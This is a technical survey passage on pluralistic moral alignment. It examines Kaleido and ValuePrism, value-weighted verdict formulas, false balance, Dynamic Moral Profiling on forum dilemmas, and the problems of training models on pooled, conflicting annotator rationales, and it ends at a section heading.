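|---|---|---|
| Generation | The case | "Value: Honesty" |
| Relevance | The case and "Value: Honesty" | "Yes" |
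| Valence | The case and "Value: Honesty" | "Either" |
| Explanation | The case and "Value: Honesty" | "Honesty may require telling the employer, or speaking to the friend first." |

For the relevance task, the researchers also took examples where the answer is "No" from the lists for other situations. For the white lie, one such example is economic well-being. Kaleido's relevance score, the probability it assigns to "Yes", is therefore closer to the chance that GPT-4 would list a consideration than to how much the consideration matters to people.

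To produce a set for a new case, the full system generates 100 candidates and scores their relevance. It drops those below a threshold, then goes through the rest in order of relevance, skipping any too similar in wording or meaning to one it has already kept. About eight usually remain, and Kaleido gives each a valence and an explanation.

Kaleido produces the valence and the explanation as separate tasks, without using either as input to the other, so they can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, someone honks ten times at a driver who cut them off. Kaleido listed safety as supporting the honking and the right to safety as opposing it. Both stayed on the list because the system compares values only with other values and rights only with other rights.

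The right to safety seems to be labelled "opposes" by mistake. Its explanation is about the danger of being cut off, which is a complaint about the other driver and not a reason against honking. On the same list, respect for others is also labelled "opposes", although its explanation describes honking as a way to show concern for people on the road. Readers can only distinguish a labelling error from a real conflict, such as the dispute between Groups A and C over honesty, by reading the explanations.

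### Adding up the considerations

Kaleido doesn't need to give a verdict, but Sorensen and colleagues show how to derive one. They multiply the valence of each consideration by its relevance and add up the results:

$$V(a)=\sum_{v} R(v\mid a)\times V(v\mid a),$$

where $a$ is the action, $v$ is a consideration on the list, $R$ is its relevance and $V(v\mid a)$ is its valence. The valence consists of three probabilities, one each for "supports", "opposes" and "either", so the sum gives three totals. The scores below are invented.

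| Consideration | Relevance | Valence (supports, opposes, either) | Relevance × valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.18, 0.09, 0.63 |
| Harm to colleagues | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.72, 0.00, 0.08 |
| Loyalty to a friend | 0.6 | 0.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.00, 0.54, 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.90, 0.63, 0.77 |

"Supports" has the highest total, so the verdict is "acceptable". This method lets anyone see where the verdict came from and change it. A user who thinks loyalty shouldn't count can set its weight to zero, which cuts the total for "opposes" to 0.09.

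Honesty mostly ends up under "either". When Sorensen and colleagues tested the formula on data with only two possible verdicts, they set "either" to zero. Doing the same here would leave honesty with 0.27 out of a total of 1.53, or about 18%, even though five of the ten annotators gave it as their main consideration. All five are sure which way honesty counts, but the label records the disagreement between Groups A and C as uncertainty.

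Two entries, "honesty towards the employer" and "honesty towards the friend", would be better. If each had a relevance of 0.9 and its valence were certain, the totals would be 1.62 for "supports", 1.44 for "opposes" and 0.14 for "either", which would make the case look much closer. Kaleido could generate both phrases, but its duplicate filter might well remove one.

The label "either" also covers considerations that depend on a missing fact. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido treated consent as a value that could support or oppose the kiss. When the researchers added that Marco doesn't agree, Kaleido classed consent as opposing it. When they added that he is sick, Kaleido also treated health as relevant and opposing. Sorensen and colleagues report similar behaviour in other cases but didn't measure it systematically.

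A fact can settle whether consent counts for or against an action. But Groups A and C still disagree about honesty when they know that nobody has spoken to the friend, so no label on a single entry for honesty can represent both views.

### Results from 2023

Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare Kaleido's and GPT-4's lists of considerations for 200 situations. The crowdworkers saw only the names of the considerations, without valences or explanations. GPT-4's lists averaged seven considerations.

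| System | Preferred to GPT-4 overall | More complete than GPT-4 | Considerations per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido, 11 billion parameters | 58.3% | 71.1% | 8.3 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 55.5% | 65.1% | 8.2 |
| The same, set to give longer lists | 58.0% | 86.1% | 11.1 |
| The same, set to give shorter lists | 39.0% | 27.4% | 5.0 |
| The same, without the relevance filter | 51.9% | 81.4% | 11.2 |
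| Kaleido, 60 million | 32.0% | 53.0% | 8.5 |

A small model can beat the model that wrote its training data because it does only one job and filters its own output. But people also liked longer lists, and Kaleido's default lists were longer than GPT-4's. The relevance filter does seem to help, since people preferred lists made with it to equally long lists made without it. Two crowdworkers comparing the same lists gave the same overall answer only 57% of the time, so the preferences were fairly noisy. The comparison used the 2023 version of GPT-4, so it doesn't show how Kaleido would do against current models.

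In a separate test, crowdworkers accepted 92.0% of the valences from the 3-billion-parameter Kaleido and 93.1% of those from GPT-4. On ValuePrism's test data, Kaleido's valence matched GPT-4's only about 81% of the time. The samples differ, but the figures suggest people sometimes accepted two different valences for the same consideration. If so, a high acceptance rate doesn't mean the accepted valences were the only defensible ones.

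Kaleido is weaker at scoring relevance. For each of 700 considerations, the researchers asked 18 people whether it was relevant. Kaleido's scores had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.31 with the share who said yes, depending on model size, so they explain less than a tenth of the variation in that share. This may be partly because GPT-4 had written all of the considerations to fit their situations, so most people found most of them relevant.

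The formula treats relevance as weight, but even a perfect relevance score wouldn't be enough to explain why the two annotators disagree about lying to the dying man, because both consider honesty and comfort relevant.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the formula could identify divisive cases. When the totals for an action are spread across different valences, their entropy is high, and people may reach different verdicts depending on which consideration they think matters most. In the expense case, the invented totals have an entropy of 1.57 bits, just below the maximum of 1.58 for three options. Entropy tended to be higher for the 680 scenarios labeled ambiguous in the MoralChoice dataset than for the 687 labeled clear. It also helped to distinguish controversial from widely accepted norms in *Social Chemistry 101*, although Kaleido was not trained on either distinction.

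Entropy can be high even when people agree. Nearly everyone would approve of breaking a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire, but a good list of values would still include the neighbour's property as a reason against it, so the totals would be spread across both sides.

Kaleido predicted verdicts less accurately than Delphi. The table gives the percentage of verdicts each model predicted correctly. The correction is a simple regression that adjusts Kaleido's output to the verdicts in each dataset.

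| Test data | Always giving the commonest verdict | Kaleido | Kaleido with correction | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online posts (Social Bias Frames) | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| *Social Chemistry 101* | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

Delphi had an advantage because its developers had trained it on verdicts like these, while Kaleido had learned only to list and label considerations. Given that difference, Kaleido's results on ETHICS and Moral Stories are good. But on the other two datasets, the uncorrected formula did only slightly better than always giving the most common verdict.

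### False balance

A model that has learned to list reasons on both sides may invent reasons for a second side when only one is reasonable. This is called *false balance*, a fault that critics also find in news reports that give a fringe view equal space.

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether Kaleido would invent support for bad actions or objections to good ones, using 20 situations of their own. Ten were bad, such as genocide and neglecting your child, and ten were good, such as making a friend smile. Kaleido listed nothing in support of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones. The researchers call this limited evidence, which seems right. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of one-sided cases, finding no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

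The actions weren't a random sample, and they were easy cases. Several were described in words that already imply they are wrong, such as "killing someone without cause" and "lying to someone just to hurt them". Nobody can justify a killing that is by definition without cause. False balance is more likely when a user describes something indefensible in neutral words.

Some examples elsewhere in the paper look contrived. In one of ten randomly chosen outputs, Kaleido listed compassion and gratitude in support of high-fiving someone because their dog has died. In ValuePrism, GPT-4 offered a duty of gratitude as a reason to tip your landlord, and 8% of participants agreed. For Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families, GPT-4 offered justice, and 24% agreed.

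Low agreement doesn't prove that a reason is contrived, because a minority can hold a reasonable view. Any cutoff, such as dropping considerations that fewer than a quarter of people accept, would remove some sincere but unpopular views along with the contrived ones. When a rationale comes from a human annotator, a researcher at least knows that somebody offered it and can ask that person about it, which isn't possible with GPT-4's rationales.

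### Later uses and criticism

Researchers still use ValuePrism, usually as one dataset among many. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) included about 1,000 sequences from it in a training mix meant to help models produce a wider range of valid answers. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) used it with five other datasets to place texts in a common space of values. ValuePrism was the largest of the six and the only one built on rights and duties.

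This later work doesn't always make clear where the rationales came from. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) tested a training method on ValuePrism's rights and duties and described the data as 31,000 situations with 218,000 "annotations". The opposing labels in ValuePrism all come from GPT-4, whereas the disagreements in another of the paper's test sets are between people, 60 of whom rated each conversation. The researchers also had a second model sort ValuePrism's entries into ten broad classes of value. Psychologists agreed with the model's sorting for 95% of a sample, which supports the classification but doesn't show that anyone holds the views.

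*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Kaleido to name the values in a text. It similarly cites the 91% approval rate and the 0.35% omission rate as results for Kaleido, but both come from the check of GPT-4's lists.

Two other recent studies compared the values identified by models with those identified by people. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), models assigned values to interviews. Their choices were close to the experts' on average, but they overemphasised security and were uncertain about different values than the experts were. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred people's values from their chats, and the results correlated moderately (about 0.58) with the same people's survey answers. When participants compared the two without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey represented them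 better. Neither study used ValuePrism, but they suggest that a model can describe human values plausibly overall and still be wrong about where people differ.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) names two limitations of ValuePrism: its values are mostly phrases of a few words, and many of its situations are moral dilemmas. He also describes newer work that trains reasoning models on the dataset to judge a case from a given value. A model told to reason from honesty would still need to determine whose version of honesty to use.

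### What a rationale set keeps and loses

A rationale set records honesty, harm to colleagues and loyalty as reasons, which a majority label or a soft label does not. A model trained on the set can therefore mention all three to a user. If the explanations are good, the model can also describe when each value applies.

The set doesn't record how many people hold each view. It would look the same if nine of the ten annotators put loyalty first and only one cared about the bonuses. A reader who sees two reasons on each side may conclude that people are evenly divided, which is false balance even if every reason is sincere.

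A list of values also doesn't show which considerations belong to the same rationale. Honesty and harm to colleagues both support telling the employer, so the incompatible rationales of Groups A and B look complementary, and the formula adds them. Someone who accepted both reasons might still approve of telling the employer when nobody is hurt, but nobody in Group B would. The same list fits both kinds of annotator, so a model trained on it can't learn how many people would change their verdict in that case. The list leaves out how much weight anyone gives each consideration.

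Researchers could recover how many people accept each consideration by asking participants to tick the ones they accept, as in the study with 613 participants. The tallies would not show which considerations the same person combines or which one decides the case for them. To learn that, researchers need each person's whole rationale, including its conditions and comparisons.

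## Sampling reasons as often as people give them

In the expense case, five of the ten annotators based their verdicts mainly on honesty, three on harm to colleagues and two on loyalty. A rationale set would list all three considerations but not how many annotators relied on each. A researcher can use these counts by drawing considerations at random, in proportion to how often people mention them, and telling a model to judge the case from the ones drawn. Over many draws, the model's verdicts should vary because it reasons from different values.

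A *value profile* is a short description of the values that a model should reason from. Russo and colleagues tested sampled profiles in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026). They first measured how far language models' verdicts and values differ from people's.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

The Moral Dilemma Dataset, by Russo and colleagues, contains 1,618 forum dilemmas with the commenters' judgments. The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text and might have memorised how a thread ended, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's style. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. These dilemmas may be unusual, since typical ones are probably easier to recognise.

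The retellings also made the models less likely to side with the narrator. On the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to the commenters' when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator (a KL divergence of 0.12), but much further away when over 90% blamed the narrator (more than 0.35). With the retellings, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14.

However, the commenters judged the original posts and the models judged the retellings. To check that the retellings kept the content, the researchers had 100 people read one version or the other and answer multiple-choice questions about it. Depending on the question, 86% to 92% of people who read a retelling chose the most common answer among readers of the original. The questions covered basics such as who was involved and what they did, so a retelling could easily lose a smaller fact that decides the case, such as whether anyone had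 already spoken to the friend, without affecting the answers.

Some retellings also leave it unclear whom to judge. In one, a 16-year-old cashier doesn't know about a store rule, and her older sister, who supervises her, files a disciplinary report. The question in the prompt is about "the main actor", who could be either sister. If a model judged the wrong one, its answer would look like a moral disagreement with the commenters.

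It is also unclear whether more commenters blame the narrator than don't. In the published paper, 63% of comments blame the narrator and 27% do not, but the 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues has these figures reversed.

### The gap in verdicts

For each dilemma $i$, Russo and colleagues asked a model for as many verdicts as there were human comments. They then measured the gap between the two groups as

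$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|,$$

where each $P_i$ is the share of verdicts that call the act acceptable. If a model approved of telling the employer ten times out of ten, its gap in the expense case would be 0.4.

They tested ten models, all from early 2025 or before, and a panel that collected verdicts from all ten. The first two rows of the table show simple rules for comparison. Their values are estimates that assume the dilemmas are spread evenly between unanimity and an even split, as they roughly are in this dataset.

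| Method | Average gap | Gap where people were most divided |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the majority verdict | about 0.25 | about 0.45 |
| Always predict an even split | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |
| OpenAI's models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Panel of ten models | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The best single models were therefore about as far from people's judgments, on average, as a rule that ignores the dilemma and always predicts an even split. The models did well when nearly everyone agreed but often settled on a single verdict when people disagreed.

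Some of the gap comes from how the researchers sampled the answers. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a particular age and gender didn't help. The gap was 0.29 with that method, or 0.27 when the researchers inferred age, gender and political leaning from the forums where commenters had posted.

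### The gap in values

To compare values, Russo and colleagues ran a version of Kaleido on every rationale, whether written by a person or a model. This produced 3,783 different expressions, many very specific, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers grouped the expressions by similarity of meaning, had GPT-4o-mini label and tidy the groups, and asked five people to revise the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

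Nine of the ten most frequently mentioned values were the same for people and models. But the models' mentions were much more concentrated. Their top ten values made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The difference was smaller within individual dilemmas. Russo and colleagues measured the entropy of the values mentioned for each dilemma and scaled it so that 0 means only one value came up and 1 means all values came up equally often. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. So part of the large difference in the overall totals may be because people choose values that fit the dilemma, while models mention autonomy and care whatever the subject.

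The value categories could also exaggerate the gap. Before the revisions, they overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a measure where 1 means clearly separate. The final list still has separate entries for "welfare" and "well-being", and for "care" and "nurturing". If people describe the same concern in more varied words than models do, people's rationales will seem to express more values. Four of the ten values that the researchers say models underuse most, including prosperity and self-care, aren't in the published list of 60.

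Length can distort these comparisons too, because a longer rationale has room for more values. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) addressed this by analysing models' rationales twice, once by counting moral words and once with a classifier that is less sensitive to length. Both methods gave the same patterns, which is reassuring, although that comparison was between models, not between models and people.

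Models may also be able to identify more considerations than they mention in a short answer. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, as philosophers had done for *MoReBench*. On 100 dilemmas, lists from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers captured 68% to 72%.

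That result supports using prompts to draw out a wider range of values, but the automated judge may have accepted fairly general points as matches. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar also measured whether a consideration appears at all rather than how often, so a model could list every value people hold and still cite autonomy four times as often as they do.

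### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues call their sampling method *Dynamic Moral Profiling*. It starts with a base distribution $G_0$, which records how often each of the 60 values appears in the human rationales across all dilemmas. Suppose there are only three values, and honesty accounts for 0.3 of all mentions, harm for 0.5 and loyalty for 0.2.

People rely on different values for different topics, so the next step gives each topic $t$ its own distribution:

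$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0).$$

Lourie and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution to describe possible splits between verdicts, and here it describes possible splits between values. The probability density of a particular split $g$ is proportional to

$$\prod_k g_k^{\alpha G_0(v_k)-1},$$

where $g_k$ is the share of value $v_k$. The draws average out to $G_0$, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps them closer to it. With $\alpha = 10$, which Russo and colleagues chose, the example becomes Dirichlet(3, 5, 2). Honesty's share then averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single draw could easily give 0.2 or 0.4.

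Taken literally, the formula produces random differences between topics, because nothing in it depends on what people wrote about the topic. Russo and colleagues say that they fit the distribution to each topic, and the usual way to do that is to add the topic's own counts. If value $v_k$ has $n_{tk}$ of the topic's $n_t$ mentions, its expected share is

$$\frac{\alpha G_0(v_k)+n_{tk}}{\alpha+n_t}.$$

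Suppose dilemmas about work contain 30 mentions, 15 of honesty, 9 of harm and 6 of loyalty. The expected shares for work are then 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Honesty's share rises from 0.3 because people mention it more often when they discuss work.

It isn't clear that Russo and colleagues sampled reasons as often as people gave them. With over 50,000 rationales, most topics should have so many mentions that any $\alpha$ between 1 and 50 would give nearly the same shares, yet their results changed a great deal over that range.

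The third step draws one profile from the topic's distribution for each human comment. Five draws from the distribution for work might produce honesty three times and harm and loyalty once each, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Russo and colleagues mention keeping only the three most prominent values in a profile.

Finally, the researchers tell the model in the prompt that it has a personal moral profile of 60 values, each with an importance score from 0 to 1, and that this profile alone should guide its judgment. If they keep only three values in a profile, the other 57 presumably get a score of 0. The model returns a verdict and a rationale. A dilemma with 32 comments gets 32 profiles and 32 verdicts, and the researchers compare the split in these verdicts with the split among the commenters.

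### How much the profiles helped

Russo and colleagues report that their method improved alignment by 64.3% and value diversity by 13.1%. The 64.3% is the relative fall in the average verdict gap, from 0.22 for the panel to 0.08, not the share of verdicts or values that now match. The 13.1% is the relative rise in entropy, from 0.46 to 0.52, which closes a little over half of the distance to people's 0.57.

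| Measure | Without profiles | With profiles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict gap, main dataset | 0.22 | 0.08 | |
| Verdict gap, 300 new dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.11 | |
| Entropy of values, main dataset | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of values, new dilemmas | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Share of mentions in the models' top ten values | 81.6% | 51.3% | |

The results on new dilemmas are the fairer test, because in the main dataset the researchers took the value frequencies from comments on the same dilemmas they tested and reported results for the $\alpha$ that worked best there. The other settings they tried had gaps between 0.12 and 0.18. On the new dilemmas, the method still cut the gap by more than half, but entropy rose by only 0.03. Some rise was to be expected, because a model that has just read a list of values will probably mention them.

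Russo and colleagues report that the gap fell from 31 percentage points to 5 where people were most divided, a result that looks too good. Even if a model's probability of approving matched the commenters' share exactly, the approval rate in 32 randomly sampled answers would differ from that share by about 7 points on average. The researchers may have calculated the 5-point figure differently from the others, perhaps by averaging the shares before comparing them.

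The topic seems to matter less than the method's design suggests. At $\alpha = 50$, where the researchers say the topics differ little from the overall distribution, the gap was still only 0.14. More than half of the improvement over the panel therefore came from profiles that hardly depended on the topic. The improvement probably didn't come only from random profiles making the model's answers more varied, because profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement. A more direct test of this would use the same 60 values but draw them all equally often.

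Most users ask a question once and would see an answer based on only one profile, so Russo and colleagues merged several profiles into a single answer that covers a range of reasonable views. They had 100 people compare a merged answer with an ordinary one for five dilemmas each. People rated the merged answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 out of 7), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The researchers call this preference statistically significant, but if people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about half the time in 500 comparisons.

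### A value without a direction

A profile gives each value a weight but no valence, so it can't distinguish Group A's appeal to honesty from Group C's. Suppose that each profile contains one value, drawn in the annotators' own proportions, and that the model approves whenever it draws harm and disapproves whenever it draws loyalty. If it approves in a share $h$ of the honesty profiles, its overall share of approvals is

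$$0.3 + 0.5h.$$

Three of the five annotators who cite honesty approve, so $h$ should be 0.6, which gives the correct total of 0.6. But the profile contains only the word "honesty", and a model is likely to interpret it the same way nearly every time. It would approve 80% of the time if it always used Group A's interpretation and 30% if it always used Group C's. These rates are wrong by 20 and 30 percentage points, even though each value comes up as often as it should.

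Sampling the valence along with the value would fix this, since a researcher could record "honesty, supports" and "honesty, opposes" separately for each case. Conditions are harder to include. Group B thinks reporting the friend is wrong when nobody is hurt, but a model given a profile that lists only "harm" might label reporting her acceptable because it appears harmless.

The profiles also don't reflect which values occur together in one person. Suppose half of the people who discuss a topic appeal to both family and tradition, and the other half to both autonomy and privacy. Each value gets a quarter of the mentions. A profile made of two independent draws will combine values from both groups half of the time, although no one in the example does so. Drawing one commenter's whole list of values would keep the real combinations and need no extra data.

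Even with realistic combinations of reasons, a model may not react as strongly as a person would. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) reports that human annotators' concerns are closely linked to how strongly they respond, but that this close link doesn't hold in language models acting as judges. The source is a short workshop presentation and doesn't cover sampled profiles, but its finding is a reason to check the strength of a model's judgments separately from the values it cites.

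### Whose reasons the profiles reproduce

The frequencies reflect only the people who comment on one forum. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that these people are comfortable discussing personal matters in public, and that an English-language forum probably reflects Western norms. A model that follows the profiles well will reproduce these biases.

Forum users also see each other's verdicts, which can change their minds. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas from the forum, then judged them again. In between, some saw how forum users had split, without any arguments, while a control group did an unrelated task. People changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments after seeing the split, compared with 5.3% in the control group.

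People who learned they were in the minority weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people in the majority. If forum users react the same way, early comments will pull later ones towards the majority, and the recorded split will understate how much people disagreed before they read the thread. On the real forum, users also read each other's reasons, which may also affect the counts of values. Asking people to judge in private would avoid both problems but would cost more.

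### Using sampled profiles to make training data

Dynamic Moral Profiling changes the prompt, not the model's parameters, so a developer can correct a profile or replace the distribution without retraining. To use the method for finetuning, a researcher would apply a form of distillation, having one model write verdicts and rationales from many sampled profiles and then training another model on that text.

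The researcher would have to decide whether to leave the profile in the training input. If it stays in, the new model learns to follow profiles, and a user can still choose one. If the researcher removes it, the new model learns to produce each kind of rationale without a profile, about as often as it appears in the training text. But then nobody can see or adjust the frequencies, and the new model learns any mistakes in the generated text. If the first model's rationales always used honesty as a reason to tell the employer, the new model would rarely produce Group C's rationale.

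Generated rationales are more useful for dilemmas that nobody has annotated than for those already in the dataset, where they would only replace people's own reasons with imitations. Because unannotated dilemmas have no human verdicts to compare the rationales with, a researcher would need to collect verdicts on at least a sample of these dilemmas before training on the rest.

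## One model trained on everyone's reasons

Annotators have already written thousands of rationales, and the simplest way to train on them directly is to pool them. Each of the ten rationales in the expense case becomes a separate training example with the same input, which doesn't identify the writer. This gives the model the conditions and comparisons that labels and lists of values leave out, but the people who wrote them contradict each other.

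### Whether rationales improve verdicts

Pooling rationales is useful only if a model learns something from them. Liu and colleagues compared training on the verdict alone with training on a rule of thumb followed by the verdict. They also tried putting a moral foundation first, meaning a broad category such as fairness or loyalty. They finetuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on 10,000 examples, and at test time each model had to write the foundation or rule itself before giving a verdict. The table shows ROUGE-L scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure the longest sequence of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that the model's verdict shares with the annotator's.

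| Text before the verdict | *Social Chemistry 101*, Mistral | *Social Chemistry 101*, Llama3 | *Moral Integrity Corpus*, Mistral | *Moral Integrity Corpus*, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.230 | 0.440 | 0.071 | 0.109 |
| Moral foundation | 0.464 | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.254 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.400 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.370 | 0.306 | 0.314 |

The results are mixed. On *Social Chemistry 101*, adding a reason doubled Mistral's score but lowered Llama3's. The reason may mainly have helped Mistral learn the format, since Mistral's verdict-only score was very low and the reason only raised it to about Llama3's verdict-only score. On the *Moral Integrity Corpus*, naming the foundation helped both models, while a rule of thumb on its own made both slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules made training harder because they are much longer than the verdicts.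 In their car crash example, the rule has twelve words and the verdict has two, so most of the loss comes from the rule.

These scores are also a poor measure of whether a verdict is right. If the annotator wrote "You should", the model would score 0.8 for "You should not", the opposite verdict, and 0 for "It's the right thing to do", which agrees with the annotator.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, measured accuracy instead. They first tested prompts on twelve open models and four moral datasets. Asking for a reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with asking for the verdict alone. A prompt based on a list of universal values and on care ethics, which emphasises empathy and responsibility within relationships, raised it by 3.7 points. Asking the model to work from basic premises (first-principles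 reasoning) raised it by 7.3.

They then had two large models write reasons and verdicts, and finetuned a 3-billion-parameter model on that text. The table shows how much the small model had to improve. Each dataset offers two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Test data | Small model, verdict alone | Small model, first principles | Teacher with 70 billion parameters, first principles |
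|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism | 50.8% | 55.6% | 78.9% |
| UniMoral | 56.2% | 62.9% | 74.3% |
| ETHICS, deontology | 51.3% | 53.7% | 75.4% |

Finetuning improved the small model on all three datasets, most of all with first-principles reasoning, and closed much of the gap to the teachers. But the experiment only compares the model before and after finetuning, so it doesn't isolate what the reasons added. A model that was barely better than guessing would probably have improved a lot from 40,000 ValuePrism verdicts without any reasons.

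In both studies, reasons sometimes help but not always. Chakraborty and colleagues' student model also had an easier task than a model trained on pooled annotations, because each teacher used the same kind of prompt for every case, while ten annotators share no prompt.

### The mixture of annotators

Suppose annotator $a$ wrote a share $s_a$ of the training examples for case $x$, and would write reason $r$ and verdict $v$ with probability $p_a(r,v \mid x)$. The loss on the pooled examples is lowest when the model's probabilities are

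$$p(r,v \mid x) = \sum_a s_a\, p_a(r,v \mid x).$$

A model trained on everyone's reasons learns a *mixture* of the annotators. The loss on a soft label is lowest when the model's probabilities match the annotators' shares, and the same argument applies to whole texts as to verdicts. If every member of a group writes the same rationale, a model that fits the expense case perfectly will write Group A's answer 30% of the time, B's 30%, C's 20% and D's 20%.

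A model generates its answer one token at a time, so it has to work out along the way whose answer it is writing. After the words $w$, the mixture gives annotator $a$ a weight of

$$\frac{s_a\, p_a(w \mid x)}{\sum_b s_b\, p_b(w \mid x)}.$$

When the targets put the reason first, Groups A and C both begin with "Honesty", so after that word A has a weight of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and C has 0.4. Group A continues with "requires disclosure" and Group C with "required speaking to the friend first". Once the model has written either phrase, the group that uses it has all the weight, and the verdict should match that group's.

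A model that perfectly reproduces the mixture of annotators' answers gives only answers that some annotator would give. Real models only approximate this mixture, and they also have to judge cases that no annotator saw. Their rationales can be incoherent or fail to support the verdict. Even a perfect mixture can give inconsistent answers across cases.

### Drifting from one annotator to another

When targets put the verdict first, those from Groups A and B both begin with "Acceptable." After writing that and Group A's sentence, a model should have ruled out Group B. If it hasn't, it might write: "Acceptable. Honesty requires disclosure, whoever gains or loses. It would be wrong to report her if nobody were hurt." Both sentences appeared in the training data after the same verdict, but no annotator accepts both.

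The risk of switching from one annotator's reasoning to another's grows with the length of the answer. If a model has a 5% chance of switching at each new sentence, a two-sentence answer stays with one annotator 95% of the time, but a ten-sentence answer does so only 63% of the time ($0.95^9$). A model that reasons at length before answering therefore has many more chances to switch than one that writes a one-line rationale, as an annotator does.

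The contradiction won't always be so obvious. A fluent model may obscure it by writing that honesty requires disclosure if somebody was hurt. Neither group holds this view, but it is coherent, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the model had combined two incompatible views.

Chakraborty and colleagues print six explanations under the heading of universal values and care ethics, but five of them appeal to another theory, such as utilitarianism or deontology, which looks like drift. In one, a doctor must choose between a child and a scientist for an organ transplant, and the explanation argues from overall benefit to society. Six chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and the models were following a prompt rather than reproducing pooled annotations. But every language model has already learned from text by people who disagree about ethics, so it may drift before anyone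 finetunes it on conflicting rationales.

### Choosing the verdict before the reason

A model can also pick a verdict and then write a reason that usually goes with it. Nobody would notice this in the original expense case, because the model writes "Acceptable" 60% of the time and follows it with A's reason as often as B's, just as the approvers did.

The problem appears in the travel-budget version, where only Group A still approves. Suppose the model treats the two cases so similarly that it still approves 60% of the time and still divides its reasons evenly. Then 30% of its answers approve of telling the employer because colleagues lose their bonuses, which none of the ten annotators would say when no colleague loses anything.

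Reason-first targets can help the model avoid the error but don't guarantee that it will. A model might learn that cases about expenses usually end in "acceptable" and make little use of the reason given before the verdict.

There is some evidence that models' moral verdicts don't always follow from their explanations. Park and colleagues found that removing the image rarely changed a model's verdict, even when its rationale relied on the image. Chakraborty and colleagues' examples may show the same problem. In one, a scientist must decide whether to publish a study that might cause panic. The researchers count two of the model's answers as wrong, yet both explanations end by choosing to publish, which is the option marked as correct. Either the model's recorded choice differed from its explanation, or the printed examples contain a mistake.

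### Inconsistent answers across cases

Even if the model avoids both of these errors, so that it gives only answers some annotator would give, it can still answer one case as Group A would and the next as Group B would.

Imagine that half of the annotators are like Group A and half are like Group B, and a user asks about several harmless breaches of the rules. One friend pads her expenses from a budget that nobody would otherwise spend, another takes home stationery that the firm was about to throw out, and so on. Type A would report every one of them and type B would report none. If the model samples each answer independently, the probability that all $k$ answers come from the same type is

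$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k}.$$

If one type makes up a share $s$ of the annotators, the probability is $s^k + (1-s)^k$.

| Linked questions | Two equally common types | One type four times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.11 |

Even when 80% of the annotators agree, a user who asks five linked questions will get consistent answers only a third of the time. The user might hear that honesty requires reporting the padded expenses, then that reporting the stationery would be wrong because nobody is hurt. Each answer would sound principled, but nothing about the two cases would explain why the answers differ.

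A test that scores one case at a time can't detect this, because the model approves each case exactly as often as the annotators do and so matches the soft label.

Making the model always give its most likely answer doesn't solve the problem either. This removes the randomness, but the most likely answer may come from type A in one case and type B in the next, depending on who annotated similar cases. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that similar training cases strongly influence the answer. They compared the model's internal representation of each test case with its representations of a sample of training cases. In 91% to 99.8% of test cases, the model gave more probability to the verdicts or rules of the training cases it had learned well and represented as most similar. If one annotator wrote most of the examples about expenses and another wrote most of those about stationery, a pooled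 model could easily follow the first on expenses and the second on stationery.

### Training on one person's answers in sequence

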